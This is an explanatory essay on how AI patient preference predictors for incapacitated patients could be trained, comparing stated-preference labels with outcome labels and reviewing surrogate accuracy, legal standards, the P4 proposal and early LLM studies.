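# Training a medical AI on patient preferences, on outcomes, or on both

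## What the model predicts and what it can be trained on

Doctors regularly treat unconscious patients who have left no instructions. Somebody has to decide whether to start dialysis, keep a ventilator running, or attempt resuscitation if the heart stops. A patient preference predictor is a model that estimates which treatment such a patient would choose if able to decide. So far these systems exist as proposals and early prototypes, and their builders have to choose whether to train them on what patients say they want, how patients fare after treatment, or both. The choice matters because a model can only learn to predict what its training data cover.

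*Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient called Ms. P. She has respiratory failure and sepsis, has been on a ventilator for almost a week, and is about to go into kidney failure. Low blood pressure and lack of oxygen have damaged her brain. Her children must soon decide about dialysis, and perhaps later about a feeding tube and a tracheostomy (a surgical opening in the windpipe for long-term breathing support). They go back over old conversations for any sign of what she would want. A predictor is meant to answer the same question, which *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* phrases as "What would this patient have wanted?"

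Her situation is common. Most people never write an advance directive, a document setting out the care they want if they lose the capacity to decide. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) add in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* that an existing directive often fails to cover the circumstances that arise. A relative or other surrogate then has to decide for the patient. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that many of these cases have no medically superior option, so the choice depends on how the patient would weigh, say, a longer life against a better one.

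### Substituted judgement and best interests

Surrogates work under one of two legal standards. Substituted judgement means deciding as the patient would have, and best interests means deciding by what would be best for the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* traces substituted judgement to respect for autonomy, and best interests to beneficence, the duty to do people good. The orthodox view is that a surrogate should follow an advance directive if there is one, use substituted judgement if enough is known about the patient's past decisions and values, and otherwise use best interests. Best interests is the only option for an infant, who has no past choices to reconstruct.

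Courts have generally put substituted judgement first where they could, as Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues note. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model statute for US states, uses the same order. A surrogate must follow the patient's directive and other goals, preferences and wishes, as far as the surrogate knows or can reasonably find them out. The surrogate turns to best interests only when these are unknown and can't reasonably be found out, and even then must give primary weight to what the patient is communicating now, including signs of pain or pleasure. Utah's statute, as published by Justia, repeats the rule almost word for word.

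If a court accepted that a surrogate could "reasonably ascertain" a patient's wishes from a model's output, the best-interests standard would no longer apply to most patients with enough data on file. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues have a similar worry, that a clinical team might feel bound by the prediction even when the family and the doctors think following it would be bad for the patient.

England and Wales have a different rule. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* state outright that best interests is not a test of substituted judgement. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, but none of the listed factors has priority over the rest. In practice the gap is narrower than this wording suggests. In the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), a hospital had sought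 approval to withhold treatments such as cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) from a man on a ventilator. His family objected, because he still took pleasure in their company. The Court of Appeal had suggested that the test of his wishes was what a reasonable patient would think. The Supreme Court rejected that test, and held that decision-makers must try to put themselves in the place of the individual patient and ask what his attitude would be. (It still upheld the Court of Appeal's result, because by then his condition had deteriorated badly.)

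Surrogates in London and Salt Lake City both have reason to ask what the patient would have decided, though the answer carries more legal weight in Salt Lake City. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes substituted judgement as combining this counterfactual question with the normative claim that the ethical choice is to do exactly what the patient would have decided. A predictor can help only with the counterfactual question.

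Real surrogates do not always follow the standard. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a national survey in which US physicians largely agreed that surrogates should put the patient's wishes first. It also cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being.

### How accurate surrogates are

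Much of the appeal of predictors comes from evidence that surrogates often guess wrong. The standard figure is that surrogates predict the patient's preference correctly 68% of the time. It comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review of 16 studies with 2,595 surrogate-patient pairs and 19,526 paired answers.

The 68% figure is how often surrogates correctly predicted patients' answers about hypothetical scenarios. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes the method. Researchers used a total of 151 scenarios across the 16 studies, asking patients which treatments they would want and separately asking each surrogate to predict the patient's answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine. After a few months,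 the doctor thinks recovery is unlikely, and the patient and surrogate are asked whether staff should try to revive the patient if the heart stops. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to save or sustain life.

The figure therefore measures how often surrogates correctly guess a competent person's answers to a questionnaire. Nobody has the corresponding figure for patients who have lost capacity, because nobody can ask them. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, when they must absorb difficult medical facts while stressed and grieving. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than the legal next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy. Several studies found that physicians were less accurate than surrogates.

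Later studies have found much the same. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71% across studies, ranging from 33% to 100%. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over with those of their partners. It found that 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation, although more than 80% of the sample felt they knew their partner's treatment wishes rather well or very well.

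Raw percentages can also overstate how well surrogates predict patients' choices. A study of 200 pairs of patients and surrogates, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, found 76.5% agreement overall. In one scenario, a choice between the clot-dissolving drug tPA and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so someone who knew nothing about them could have been more accurate by always answering "yes". The study also calculated kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.18 in that scenario and −0.02 in another. For the same reason, a predictor's accuracy of 70% means little unless we know what share of patients gave the most common answer.

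### What a training label is

A predictor learns from examples that each pair facts about a case with a recorded answer, called the training label (or training target). The facts include age, diagnosis, test results and perhaps things the patient has written. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as it can across all the examples. For a new patient, the model estimates what the label would be.

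This procedure trains the model to predict the labels, whether or not they stand for what the builders hoped. A label is only what somebody recorded, though practitioners often call labels the "ground truth". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of medical data in which poor care and barriers to access have left illnesses undiagnosed. A model that learns from such data will reproduce the missed diagnoses.

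The best-known medical case is a commercial tool that health systems used to pick out patients for extra care. Its makers wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need and used future healthcare cost as the label. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* recounts that Obermeyer and colleagues showed the health system had historically spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the tool gave Black patients lower need scores. Checking the predictions against actual costs would not have exposed the problem, because the model had learned to predict cost. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that Obermeyer and colleagues improved both accuracy and equity by changing the label to a more direct measure of need.

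A suitable label may also be missing for some patients. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) studies this problem in models that predict neurological recovery after cardiac arrest. Developers can fill in the missing labels in several ways, and the paper finds that there may be no principled reason to prefer one of them.

### The candidate labels

For a model meant to guide treatment, six sorts of label are on offer.

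| Label | Example of a recorded answer | What the model learns to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a hypothetical scenario | "No" to resuscitation in a permanent coma, on a survey | How this person would answer the survey |
| Actual choice | The patient agreed to dialysis last spring | What this person would agree to when a doctor offers it |
| Code status (the record of whether to resuscitate) | A "do not resuscitate" order in the chart | Which order the chart would contain |
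| Clinician's judgement | A doctor's rating of intensive care as inappropriate | How a doctor would rate the case |
| Clinical outcome | Alive and neurologically recovered six months after cardiac arrest | The chance of that result |
| Patient-reported outcome | The patient's own pain score a year after surgery | The score this person would give |

Preference prediction usually uses people's answers to hypothetical scenarios. The survey-based predictor that *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes would collect these on a large scale, alongside people's demographic details, values and experiences. The answers come from patients themselves, but they concern an imagined future and depend heavily on the wording. Of the Swiss respondents, 63.3% wanted resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped in their current state of health, yet 94.6% would forgo life-prolonging measures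 after an accident, stroke or heart attack that they were unlikely to recover from mentally. These two answers can be consistent because the questions describe very different prospects, although Meier and colleagues treat this sort of combination as inconsistent. A data set that recorded only a yes or no to life-saving treatment would lose the difference between the two situations.

A patient's actual choice had real stakes for them, but it also reflects what the doctor offered that day and what the patient understood.

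Code status is convenient to train on because hospitals already hold it in machine-readable form for large numbers of patients, but it is a preference label only if the order matches what the patient wants. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a multicentre study in which the orders in the medical record agreed with patients' expressed preferences 30.2% of the time. A model that reproduced those orders perfectly would have been wrong about the patients roughly seven times in ten, yet it would have scored perfectly when tested against the same records. Clinicians' judgements can also differ from what patients want. The same review cites a study in which clinicians disagreed with patients or their surrogates about whether treatment was appropriate around a third of the time.

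Outcome labels record what happened after treatment. Staff can observe some outcomes, such as survival and disability, but patients have to report others, such as pain, function and quality of life. The review *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* describes models that researchers have built to predict these patient-reported scores. Such outcomes are easy to confuse with preferences because the patient supplies both, but someone who reports bad pain a year after an operation may still be glad they had the operation.

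The term "preference learning" can also mislead, because in machine learning it commonly means training a model on comparisons. A rater marks the better of two outputs, and the model learns to produce outputs that raters favour. The raters may be contractors or, for medical systems, clinicians, so a company can truthfully say that it trained a medical model on human preferences when no patient supplied any of them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare*, the economists Bundorf and Polyakova (2022) make the related complaint that machine-based expert advice "imposes expert preferences on individual choices".

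### Probabilities and utilities

Bundorf and Polyakova start from the standard economic account of choice under uncertainty, which gives a precise way to see what each label contains. The value of an action *a* is its expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* given *a*) × u(*o*), summed over all the possible outcomes *o*

Here p(*o* given *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the patient has treatment *a*, and u(*o*) is its utility, a number for how much this patient values it. The best treatment is the one with the highest total. Bundorf and Polyakova call the probabilities "prediction" and the utilities "preferences". A doctor or a model may know the probabilities better than the patient does, but the utilities are the patient's own. The everyday word "preference" blurs this distinction because people use it both for wanting a treatment and for valuing a state of health. *Patient- and person-reports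 on healthcare* gives a generally accepted definition that covers both, and warns that the result of measuring a preference depends on how the question is framed.

Two hypothetical patients, Ruth and Martin, have the same illness, age and scans. If they stay on life support, each has a 20% chance of a good recovery, a 50% chance of surviving with severe cognitive disability, and a 30% chance of dying. With comfort care alone, each will certainly die. On a scale where death is 0 and a good recovery is 1, Ruth would still value life with the disability and rates it 0.4, while Martin thinks it worse than being dead and rates it −0.6.

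| | Life support | Comfort care | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.40 | 0 | Life support |
| Martin | 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.10 | 0 | Comfort care |

Both choose correctly, and even a perfect medical forecast would not make them agree. With these odds, the correct choice changes at a utility of −0.4 for the disabled state. A negative utility, meaning a state worse than death, is plausible. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which a majority of seriously ill patients rated several conditions, including needing a breathing tube to live, as equal to or worse than death.

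A model trained to predict survival would estimate a 70% chance with life support and 0% without it for both patients. Anyone who picks the option with the better survival odds will treat Ruth as she would wish and Martin against his will. If the model is instead trained on the treatment each patient chose, it has identical medical facts with opposite labels, so the best it can do is give each patient a 50% chance of choosing life support. To tell Ruth from Martin, it needs information about what they value.

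In December 2022, Bundorf and Polyakova doubted that AI could supply this. One common commercial method predicts a person's satisfaction from the choices of similar people. They objected that it assumes those people chose well, when there is plenty of evidence that people often don't. Expert advice avoids that assumption but ignores differences between patients. They added that patients may not have well-formed utilities to discover, and that doctors help patients work them out. The predictors that researchers have built since then in effect test that doubt. But doctors can help a patient work out her utilities only if she can take part in the conversation, and Ms. P cannot.

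The formula also shows why a recorded choice of treatment can go out of date while the patient's values stay the same. Suppose a new therapy raises the chance of a good recovery to 35% and cuts the chance of severe disability to 35%. Martin's total for life support becomes 0.35 − 0.21 = 0.14, so he should now accept it. But the data set still contains his old refusal, which reflects the odds he believed he faced when he gave it.

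## The case for training on what patients say they want

The case for preference labels starts with a competent adult's right to refuse treatment. She may refuse dialysis even if every doctor on the ward thinks it would help her, and she doesn't have to show that refusing will make her life better. *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) describes the usual rules for unconscious patients as an attempt to extend this right to people who can no longer exercise it. If that is the aim, a forecast of the patient's outcome can inform the decision but can't settle it, because the right to refuse doesn't depend on the outcome.

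Many treatment choices also depend more on values than on medical facts. Two physicians make this point in *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Among people with back pain whose scans look the same, some may want to return to physical work quickly, even if that means surgery, while others may accept a slower recovery to avoid an operation. The physicians also describe a retired teacher who was frightened because an AI symptom checker had "favored" an invasive heart procedure. The teacher most wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren, and medication with monitoring suited those goals better. The physicians estimate that roughly a quarter of US healthcare spending involves decisions like these. However, their patients could all speak for themselves, and the physicians' solution is to ask them what they want.

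The last part of the argument is that preference labels, even from people who only imagined the illness, come closer than any other label to the question a surrogate has to answer. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate must decide what this patient would choose. A preference label records what somebody chose, or said they would choose, in a similar situation. An outcome label records how people fared, so the surrogate would still have to infer from it what this patient would want. That inference fails for Ruth and Martin, who have the same prognosis and want opposite things.

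Rid and Wendler would use a predictor only when it is unclear both what the patient would want and which treatment would be best for her. This makes their position easier to defend, because the prediction never conflicts with a clear medical answer. Predictions may also be useful outside substituted judgement. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose using them to improve best-interests decisions, which in England must already take the patient's wishes into account (*AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*).

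### Building a predictor from a survey

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler suggested a preference predictor in 2007, and Rid and Wendler worked out a design in 2014, before large language models existed. Rid and Wendler would begin by surveying a representative sample of adults in a country such as the United States. Each person would answer 110 to 130 questions. About 83 of these would supply the model's inputs, including age, education, income, current health, symptoms of depression, religion, attitudes to death and experience of intensive care. Six more would cover general goals, such as prolonging life even if its quality suffers.

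The labels would come from the remaining questions, in which each respondent considers 10 to 20 scenarios. Every scenario specifies how impaired the patient's thinking is before treatment, how burdensome and risky the treatment is, what condition the patient may end up in, how likely each result is, and how long it would last. The alternative to treatment is always palliative care and death. In one example, an unconscious patient faces highly burdensome treatment, with a good chance of returning to good health for a normal lifespan, a low chance of 6 to 12 months in poor condition, and a slight chance of death. The respondent marks how much they would want the treatment on one scale and how strongly they feel about it on another.

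Rid and Wendler chose this format because they thought older questionnaires left out what people most need to know. A typical one asked whether you would want gallbladder surgery if you had Alzheimer's disease, without giving your prospects after the surgery. In terms of the expected-utility formula, the newer scenarios supply the probabilities, so differences between respondents should come mainly from their utilities. This also goes some way towards solving the problem of Martin's outdated refusal. When a new therapy improves the odds, the model can use answers to a scenario with better odds. (Respondents may still bring false beliefs of their own to a question: Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, found that older Swiss adults who overestimated survival after resuscitation were more likely to want it.)

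Training then means fitting a statistical model that relates people's characteristics to their answers. Rid and Wendler left the choice of method open. To use the model, a clinician would enter the details of a patient, such as a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. The model would output the probability that she would want treatment.

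In 2014, Rid and Wendler had no direct evidence that this would predict her wishes more accurately than her family could, so they argued in two steps. In a study of 401 people and the surrogates they had chosen, the average person's preferences predicted what a patient wanted just as accurately as the surrogate did. A second study, which applied one common view about life-saving treatment to 47 scenarios, had a similar result. Rid and Wendler reasoned that if the average does as well as a surrogate, a prediction that also takes account of age, religion and other characteristics should do better. This second step is a hypothesis, as they acknowledged, and it depends on those characteristics being related to preferences strongly enough to improve on the average.

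They also expected practical problems. People who dislike thinking about incapacity are less likely to leave instructions and may also be less willing to take the survey, so the model could have the least data on the patients who need it most. The patient's details would usually come from the surrogate, who can reliably report her age and sex but may not know how much she feared suffering, or may project his own religious feeling onto her.

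Rid and Wendler hoped that a prediction would also comfort families. At least a third of surrogates find the experience emotionally burdensome, and those who believe they know the patient's wishes tend to cope better. "I was carrying out her wishes," one explained. But a family that hears "70% likely" also learns of a 30% chance of getting it wrong, and Rid and Wendler acknowledged that this might make things worse for some.

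### The first working models

The first published machine-learning version came eleven years later. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. The label was whether each participant would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped.

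They trained three models, each for a different situation. The simple model used only demographic data, which a hospital could find out about almost anyone. The clinical model used data that an electronic health record would probably contain. The personalised model added richer information about the individual's preferences, which somebody would have to collect beforehand. The researchers tested the models with fivefold cross-validation. They split the participants into five groups, trained on four, predicted the answers of the fifth, and repeated this for each group, so every prediction was for someone whose answer was not used to train the model.

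All three models, even the demographic one, predicted participants' answers better than the participants' partners did, and the best model was 70.6% accurate. This is the first real support for Rid and Wendler's hypothesis.

The size of this advantage is uncertain. The 70.6% is only slightly above the 68% average for surrogates in the 2006 review. In the separate Swiss survey of couples, as many as 72.7% may have been right about resuscitation, and a different sample or a different way of counting "don't know" answers might erase the models' lead. *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life* reports that 58.6% of a Swiss sample from the same survey wanted resuscitation, so guessing that everyone wants it would also do fairly well. The label also covers only one treatment, and respondents had to imagine their own chances of recovery, which Rid and Wendler's scenarios would have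 specified.

### The objection that the data come from other people

Some critics would reject such a model even if it were much more accurate. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the personalised predictor, attributes this objection to John and Sharadin, who both published versions of it in 2018. In its strong form, the objection is that decisions for a formerly autonomous person should rest only on reasons, values and evidence that the person took into account, or would have.

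The 2024 paper's example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She depends on tube feeding, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want it to continue. A survey-based predictor might find that most young women of her background would not want it to. Perhaps S wouldn't either, but other young women's wishes would hardly be her reason. The critics think that a doctor who stops the feeding because of the prediction has treated her as a member of a group, even if the prediction is correct.

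One reply is that respecting S's autonomy just means reaching the decision she would have reached. Earp and colleagues' 2024 paper adds a comparison with human surrogates. If a husband correctly reports, from a recent conversation, what his wife would want, but has no idea why, nobody would think he had failed to respect her. This is a good answer to critics who demand that a predictor understand the patient's reasons, but it doesn't fully answer John and Sharadin, because the husband got his information from his wife, while the survey-based model relies on information from strangers.

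If a survey-based model were right about 75 patients in 100 and families were right about 68, preferring the families because their evidence is more personal would give seven more patients in every hundred a decision they would have rejected. Someone who objects to the model on these grounds has to believe that the source of a decision matters enough to justify those mistakes. Some patients may believe that about their own care, and they could refuse the model in advance.

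### The personalised predictor

Earp and colleagues proposed the P4 to avoid this trade-off. It would draw on what the patient herself had written and done.

First, the builders collect material by or about the patient, with her permission or, if she cannot give it, her surrogate's. The most useful material would be medical: health records, earlier treatment decisions, questionnaires about her values, and choice experiments that she completed while well. They could add emails, blog posts, social media activity, and browsing and shopping histories. If she can no longer supply anything, friends and family could answer questions about her.

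Next, the builders fine-tune a large language model. The model has already learned from an enormous amount of other people's text, and fine-tuning continues its training on her material. In the version Earp and colleagues describe, this changes mainly the last few layers of the network. The builders can give some material more influence by training the model on it more times, so that her health questionnaire counts for more than her shopping.

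Finally, doctors and family describe the situation to the model and ask what S would want. Earp and colleagues hope the model could also estimate how strongly she would want it, how sure she would be, and how she would like the decision made, for instance whether her family should make the final decision. It might predict that S would want tube feeding to continue, although most women like her would not.

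The training target here differs from Rid and Wendler's. In ordinary fine-tuning on text, a model learns to predict the next word, so a model fine-tuned on S's emails learns to write like S. Only the questionnaires, choice experiments and past treatment decisions contain preference labels in the strict sense. The rest of the plan relies on the inference that a model that has learned to reproduce how a person writes has also learned what she would choose in intensive care. In 2024 the evidence for this came from other fields, for example from models that predicted people's film ratings or their answers to new survey questions. The paper conceded that it is "no small leap" from films to life-or-death decisions.

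In their 2026 defence, Earp and colleagues cite a stronger result. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people about their lives for about two hours each, then had a language model use each interview to answer survey questions as that person. The model matched participants' answers about 85% as well as participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. Earp and colleagues write that accuracy of something like 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the surrogates' score isn't adjusted for people's consistency. If participants repeated, say, 80% of their own answers, the model got 68% of answers right, which is the surrogates' average. Adjusting for consistency is a fair way to judge a model, because nobody can predict answers that people give at random, but a fair comparison would adjust the surrogates' score in the same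 way.

Whether the P4 escapes the objection about other people's data depends on how well the fine-tuning works. Starke and Jox, two of the researchers behind the Swiss models, had earlier warned that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Its answers would then give the majority's opinion in S's style, and her family might trust them more than a survey statistic for no good reason. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that experiments can settle. That seems right, but until someone runs those experiments, the P4's main ethical advantage over the survey-based predictor is unproven.

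Earp and colleagues suggest that, as a safeguard, the model could give reasons for people to check. It might cite an email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive like that. The family could look up the email and judge how much weight it deserves, though other critics have objected that they could also have read it without the model. Social media posts are weaker evidence, since people often write them to make an impression. Earp and colleagues reply that people also try to look good when they discuss their wishes with doctors and relatives. That is true, but those conversations are at least about medical treatment.

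### Tests on individual people's choices

As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished and formally tested a detailed prototype of the P4. Other experiments bear on whether a language model can learn one person's medical preferences, and the most realistic comes from Singapore. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people aged 40 and over to "train" an AI agent to decide about resuscitation for them. They listed the activities and goals that mattered to them and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in conflict. In each one, they recorded their own decision, saw the agent's recommendation and reasoning, and gave feedback for the next round. The software put each person's latest answers into the next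 prompt to GPT-4o, without fine-tuning the model.

Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the project page of a Singapore team developing a P4, cites this figure as an early result. But participants judged the agent's answer after reading its argument. In nine of those 65 cases, they had first chosen the opposite and then said the agent's answer matched what they wanted. The agent matched the decisions people made before seeing its recommendation in 56 of 75 cases, or 74.7%.

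The lower number is the relevant one for an unconscious patient, who can't be persuaded. The nine reversals may have happened because the agent helped people see what they really wanted, or just because it argued well. If a few sentences from a chatbot can change someone's answer about resuscitation, the answer may not have been very settled, but a preference label would still record it as settled.

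A 2026 study of a method called dilemma training reported a much larger improvement, with 81.7% accuracy against 55.0% for unaided surrogates, but it involved only 12 patient-surrogate pairs. If the pairs count equally, getting one patient entirely right instead of entirely wrong adds 8.3 percentage points, so the 26.7-point gap amounts to little more than three pairs. The surrogates' accuracy was also well below the usual 68%, and 12 luckier or better-informed surrogates might have halved the gap. The result is a good reason to run a larger study, but it doesn't justify much more.

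Researchers can get larger samples by using synthetic patients. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, presented at the 2026 conference of the health-economics society ISPOR, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues started from a discrete-choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two options that differ in several features. Real patients had chosen between donor kidneys that differed in how long they would work normally, how long they would work poorly, and how long the patient would have to wait. The researchers used a statistical model of those answers to generate 605 synthetic patients who made six choices each. They then showed GPT-4 some of a patient's choices and asked it to predict another. GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice, 78.2% after three and 80.0% after five.

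So GPT-4 can use a person's earlier choices, at least a little, though going from one choice to five gained only 4.5 points. But a formula produced all these choices by weighing the same three features. Real patients get tired, misread the question, or care about something the researchers left out, so a test on synthetic patients can't show how well GPT-4 would work with real patients' choices.

The same team's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* shows that accuracy depends heavily on the task. It used 50 synthetic cancer patients choosing between treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. With five sample answers, GPT-4 was right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Its accuracy rose to 64% with ten examples, then more slowly to about 70% with 28.

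Evidence from a related question, who should receive a scarce kidney, is less encouraging. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a respondent's decisions and asked them to predict others. The examples produced little or no consistent improvement. Yet a small, conventional neural network trained on the same 20 decisions predicted up to 82.4% of that respondent's choices, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use. These are moral views about other people's treatment, so the result may not carry over to a patient's own care. Still, it suggests that a small model trained on a patient's answers to a few dozen well-chosen questions could serve her better than a chatbot given all her email.

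### A recorded choice can differ from what the patient values

Earp and colleagues' 2026 paper complicates the argument that preference labels have the advantage of recording the patient's own decision. Replying to another critic, Schwan, they agree that when fear, weakness of will or a passing mood would drive a person's choice, the P4 should identify the treatment that fits her deeper values rather than predict that choice. Their example is a patient who always refused intravenous drugs because of a morbid fear of needles. Now that she is unconscious, they think doctors shouldn't withhold the drugs for that reason.

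Suppose a patient has refused treatment because she fears needles. Most people would agree that this was a lapse and didn't reflect her values, but a model trained on her past decisions would learn to predict refusal. To prevent this, somebody has to decide which of her choices expressed her values and which were lapses. That is harder to decide when someone who dreads hospitals refuses chemotherapy. The argument for preference labels starts from the patient's authority to decide, whether or not others think she is deciding well. When the model's builders correct her recorded choices, they take over some of that authority.

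### Setting and timing

No hospital has successfully put a preference predictor into clinical use, nearly two decades after the first proposal. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) think this is because developers have been building sophisticated copies of advance directives, not because of the ethical debates or a lack of accuracy. Such a model produces a few general preferences that are supposed to hold everywhere, and ignores the setting, the timing and the relationships around the patient.

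Their case study is neuro-intensive care, where patients arrive with severe brain injuries and doctors must decide quickly. Suppose a man's prognosis will be much clearer in a week. His family may be less interested in whether he would accept severe disability in general than in whether he would want to spend that week on a ventilator to find out. He might accept the week but not another month after it. His answer might also depend on whether his daughter could get there in time.

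This criticism applies less to Rid and Wendler's design than to Starke and colleagues' models, because Rid and Wendler's scenarios specify the burden of treatment and the likelihood and duration of each result. But their respondents choose once, between treatment and palliative care, and can't choose to wait and see. Ferrario and colleagues conclude that developers should design predictors around the decisions that a particular unit faces. For the man on the ventilator, that would require labels that record how long people would want doctors to keep trying and at what point to stop, which a single yes or no to resuscitation doesn't record.

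## The case for training on how patients fare

Patients mostly want treatments such as ventilation and dialysis for their results, and the case for outcome labels starts from this. The man on the ventilator might accept another week there because of what could follow it. If he cares about whether he will recognise his daughter in six months, it makes sense to predict that. His "yes" or "no" to treatment depends on how likely he thinks it is, and he may have the odds wrong.

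A recorded choice can go out of date, as Martin's refusal did when a new therapy improved his chances. An outcome label records what happened, regardless of what he believed about the odds, and a hospital can keep adding cases as treatments improve.

Researchers can also check a forecast of an outcome. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of leaving hospital alive, researchers can later see whether about 70 did. They have no comparable way to check a prediction that an unconscious patient would have chosen dialysis.

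Many patients also have no usable wishes on record. About a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack capacity when key medical decisions have to be made, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Their advance directives, if they have any, typically cover resuscitation, intubation and hospital admission, but seldom feeding tubes or months on a ventilator (*Predicting patient reported outcome measures*). Other patients stated a wish while misinformed about the treatment. But every treated patient has an outcome, although someone still has to record it.

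Some patients, though, refuse treatment for reasons unrelated to results. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may agree with her doctors about her chances with and without it. So anyone who uses a forecast of results for substituted judgement still has to explain how it shows what the patient would have chosen.

### From a predicted score to a predicted choice

Jeremy Balch and colleagues at the University of Florida offer an explanation in *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024). They consider a preference predictor to be "at its core, a task of predicting patient-reported outcomes". They start from a shortage of data. When an incapacitated patient dies, nobody can find out whether she received the care she wanted, so current practice treats her last stated wishes as the truth. Patients who keep their capacity can report how life is after treatment, and hospitals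 already collect many of these reports. The argument has three steps:

1. Researchers can train a model on patients who are able to answer, so that it predicts how a person with given characteristics, and a given view of their current quality of life, will rate life after a treatment.
2. The model can make the same prediction for a patient who is unable to answer.
3. Anyone who knows how a patient would rate life after the treatment knows whether the patient would prefer to have it.

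The third step, the bridging premise, connects an outcome to a preference. Balch and colleagues' proposal depends on this premise, but they state it in one sentence and don't argue for it. None of the 20 theoretical papers they found on preference predictors directly discussed patient-reported outcome measures.

The premise is very plausible for some decisions. Suppose a woman's knee keeps her awake at night, and a model correctly predicts that a replacement would cut her pain from 8 out of 10 to 2 and let her walk to the shops. She can compare her life before and after on the same scale. Unless she especially dreads surgery, the forecast nearly settles what she would choose.

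Getting from a score to a choice is much harder for Ms. P, the woman on the ventilator whose kidneys are failing. Suppose a model predicts that with dialysis and a tracheostomy she would rate her health at 35 out of 100 in a year. With comfort care she would be dead by then, so there would be no rating to compare. Some people who score 35 are glad to be alive and others aren't. The builders could pick a cut-off, but then they would be deciding which lives are worth prolonging.

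A single predicted score also leaves out risk. An expected rating of 50 might mean a near-certain 50 or equal chances of 90 and 10, and a patient who would accept one might refuse the other. A score taken a year later also doesn't measure how bad the months in intensive care were.

The score also depends on what patients are asked. After a transfusion, the Jehovah's Witness might truthfully report less pain and more energy, and still wish that the doctors had let her die. A questionnaire about symptoms would record a success. Asking whether she was glad to have had the treatment would get closer to her preference, but her answer could still differ from what she wanted beforehand, because the way people judge their lives can change after an illness, as it does for many patients who adapt to disability.

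### How well models predict patients' own scores

The first step of the argument is easier to test, and most of the paper by Balch and colleagues tests it. They found 68 studies from January 2019 to May 2024 that used machine learning to predict a patient-reported outcome after a distinct medical event, based only on information from before it. Of these, 33 were about orthopaedic surgery on the limbs, and 17 were about knee replacement alone. The others included spinal surgery, cancer treatment and psychotherapy. Most of these patients could plan their treatment and describe their symptoms beforehand, so their position was very different from Ms. P's.

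The studies used 34 different outcome measures. Some were specific to a body part, such as the Knee injury and Osteoarthritis Outcome Score (KOOS), which covers pain, symptoms, daily activities and quality of life. Others were general, such as the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. In some studies, researchers asked patients how satisfied they were. In 20 studies, researchers converted the change in a score to a yes-or-no label by checking whether it exceeded the "minimal clinically important difference", the smallest improvement that patients would find meaningful.

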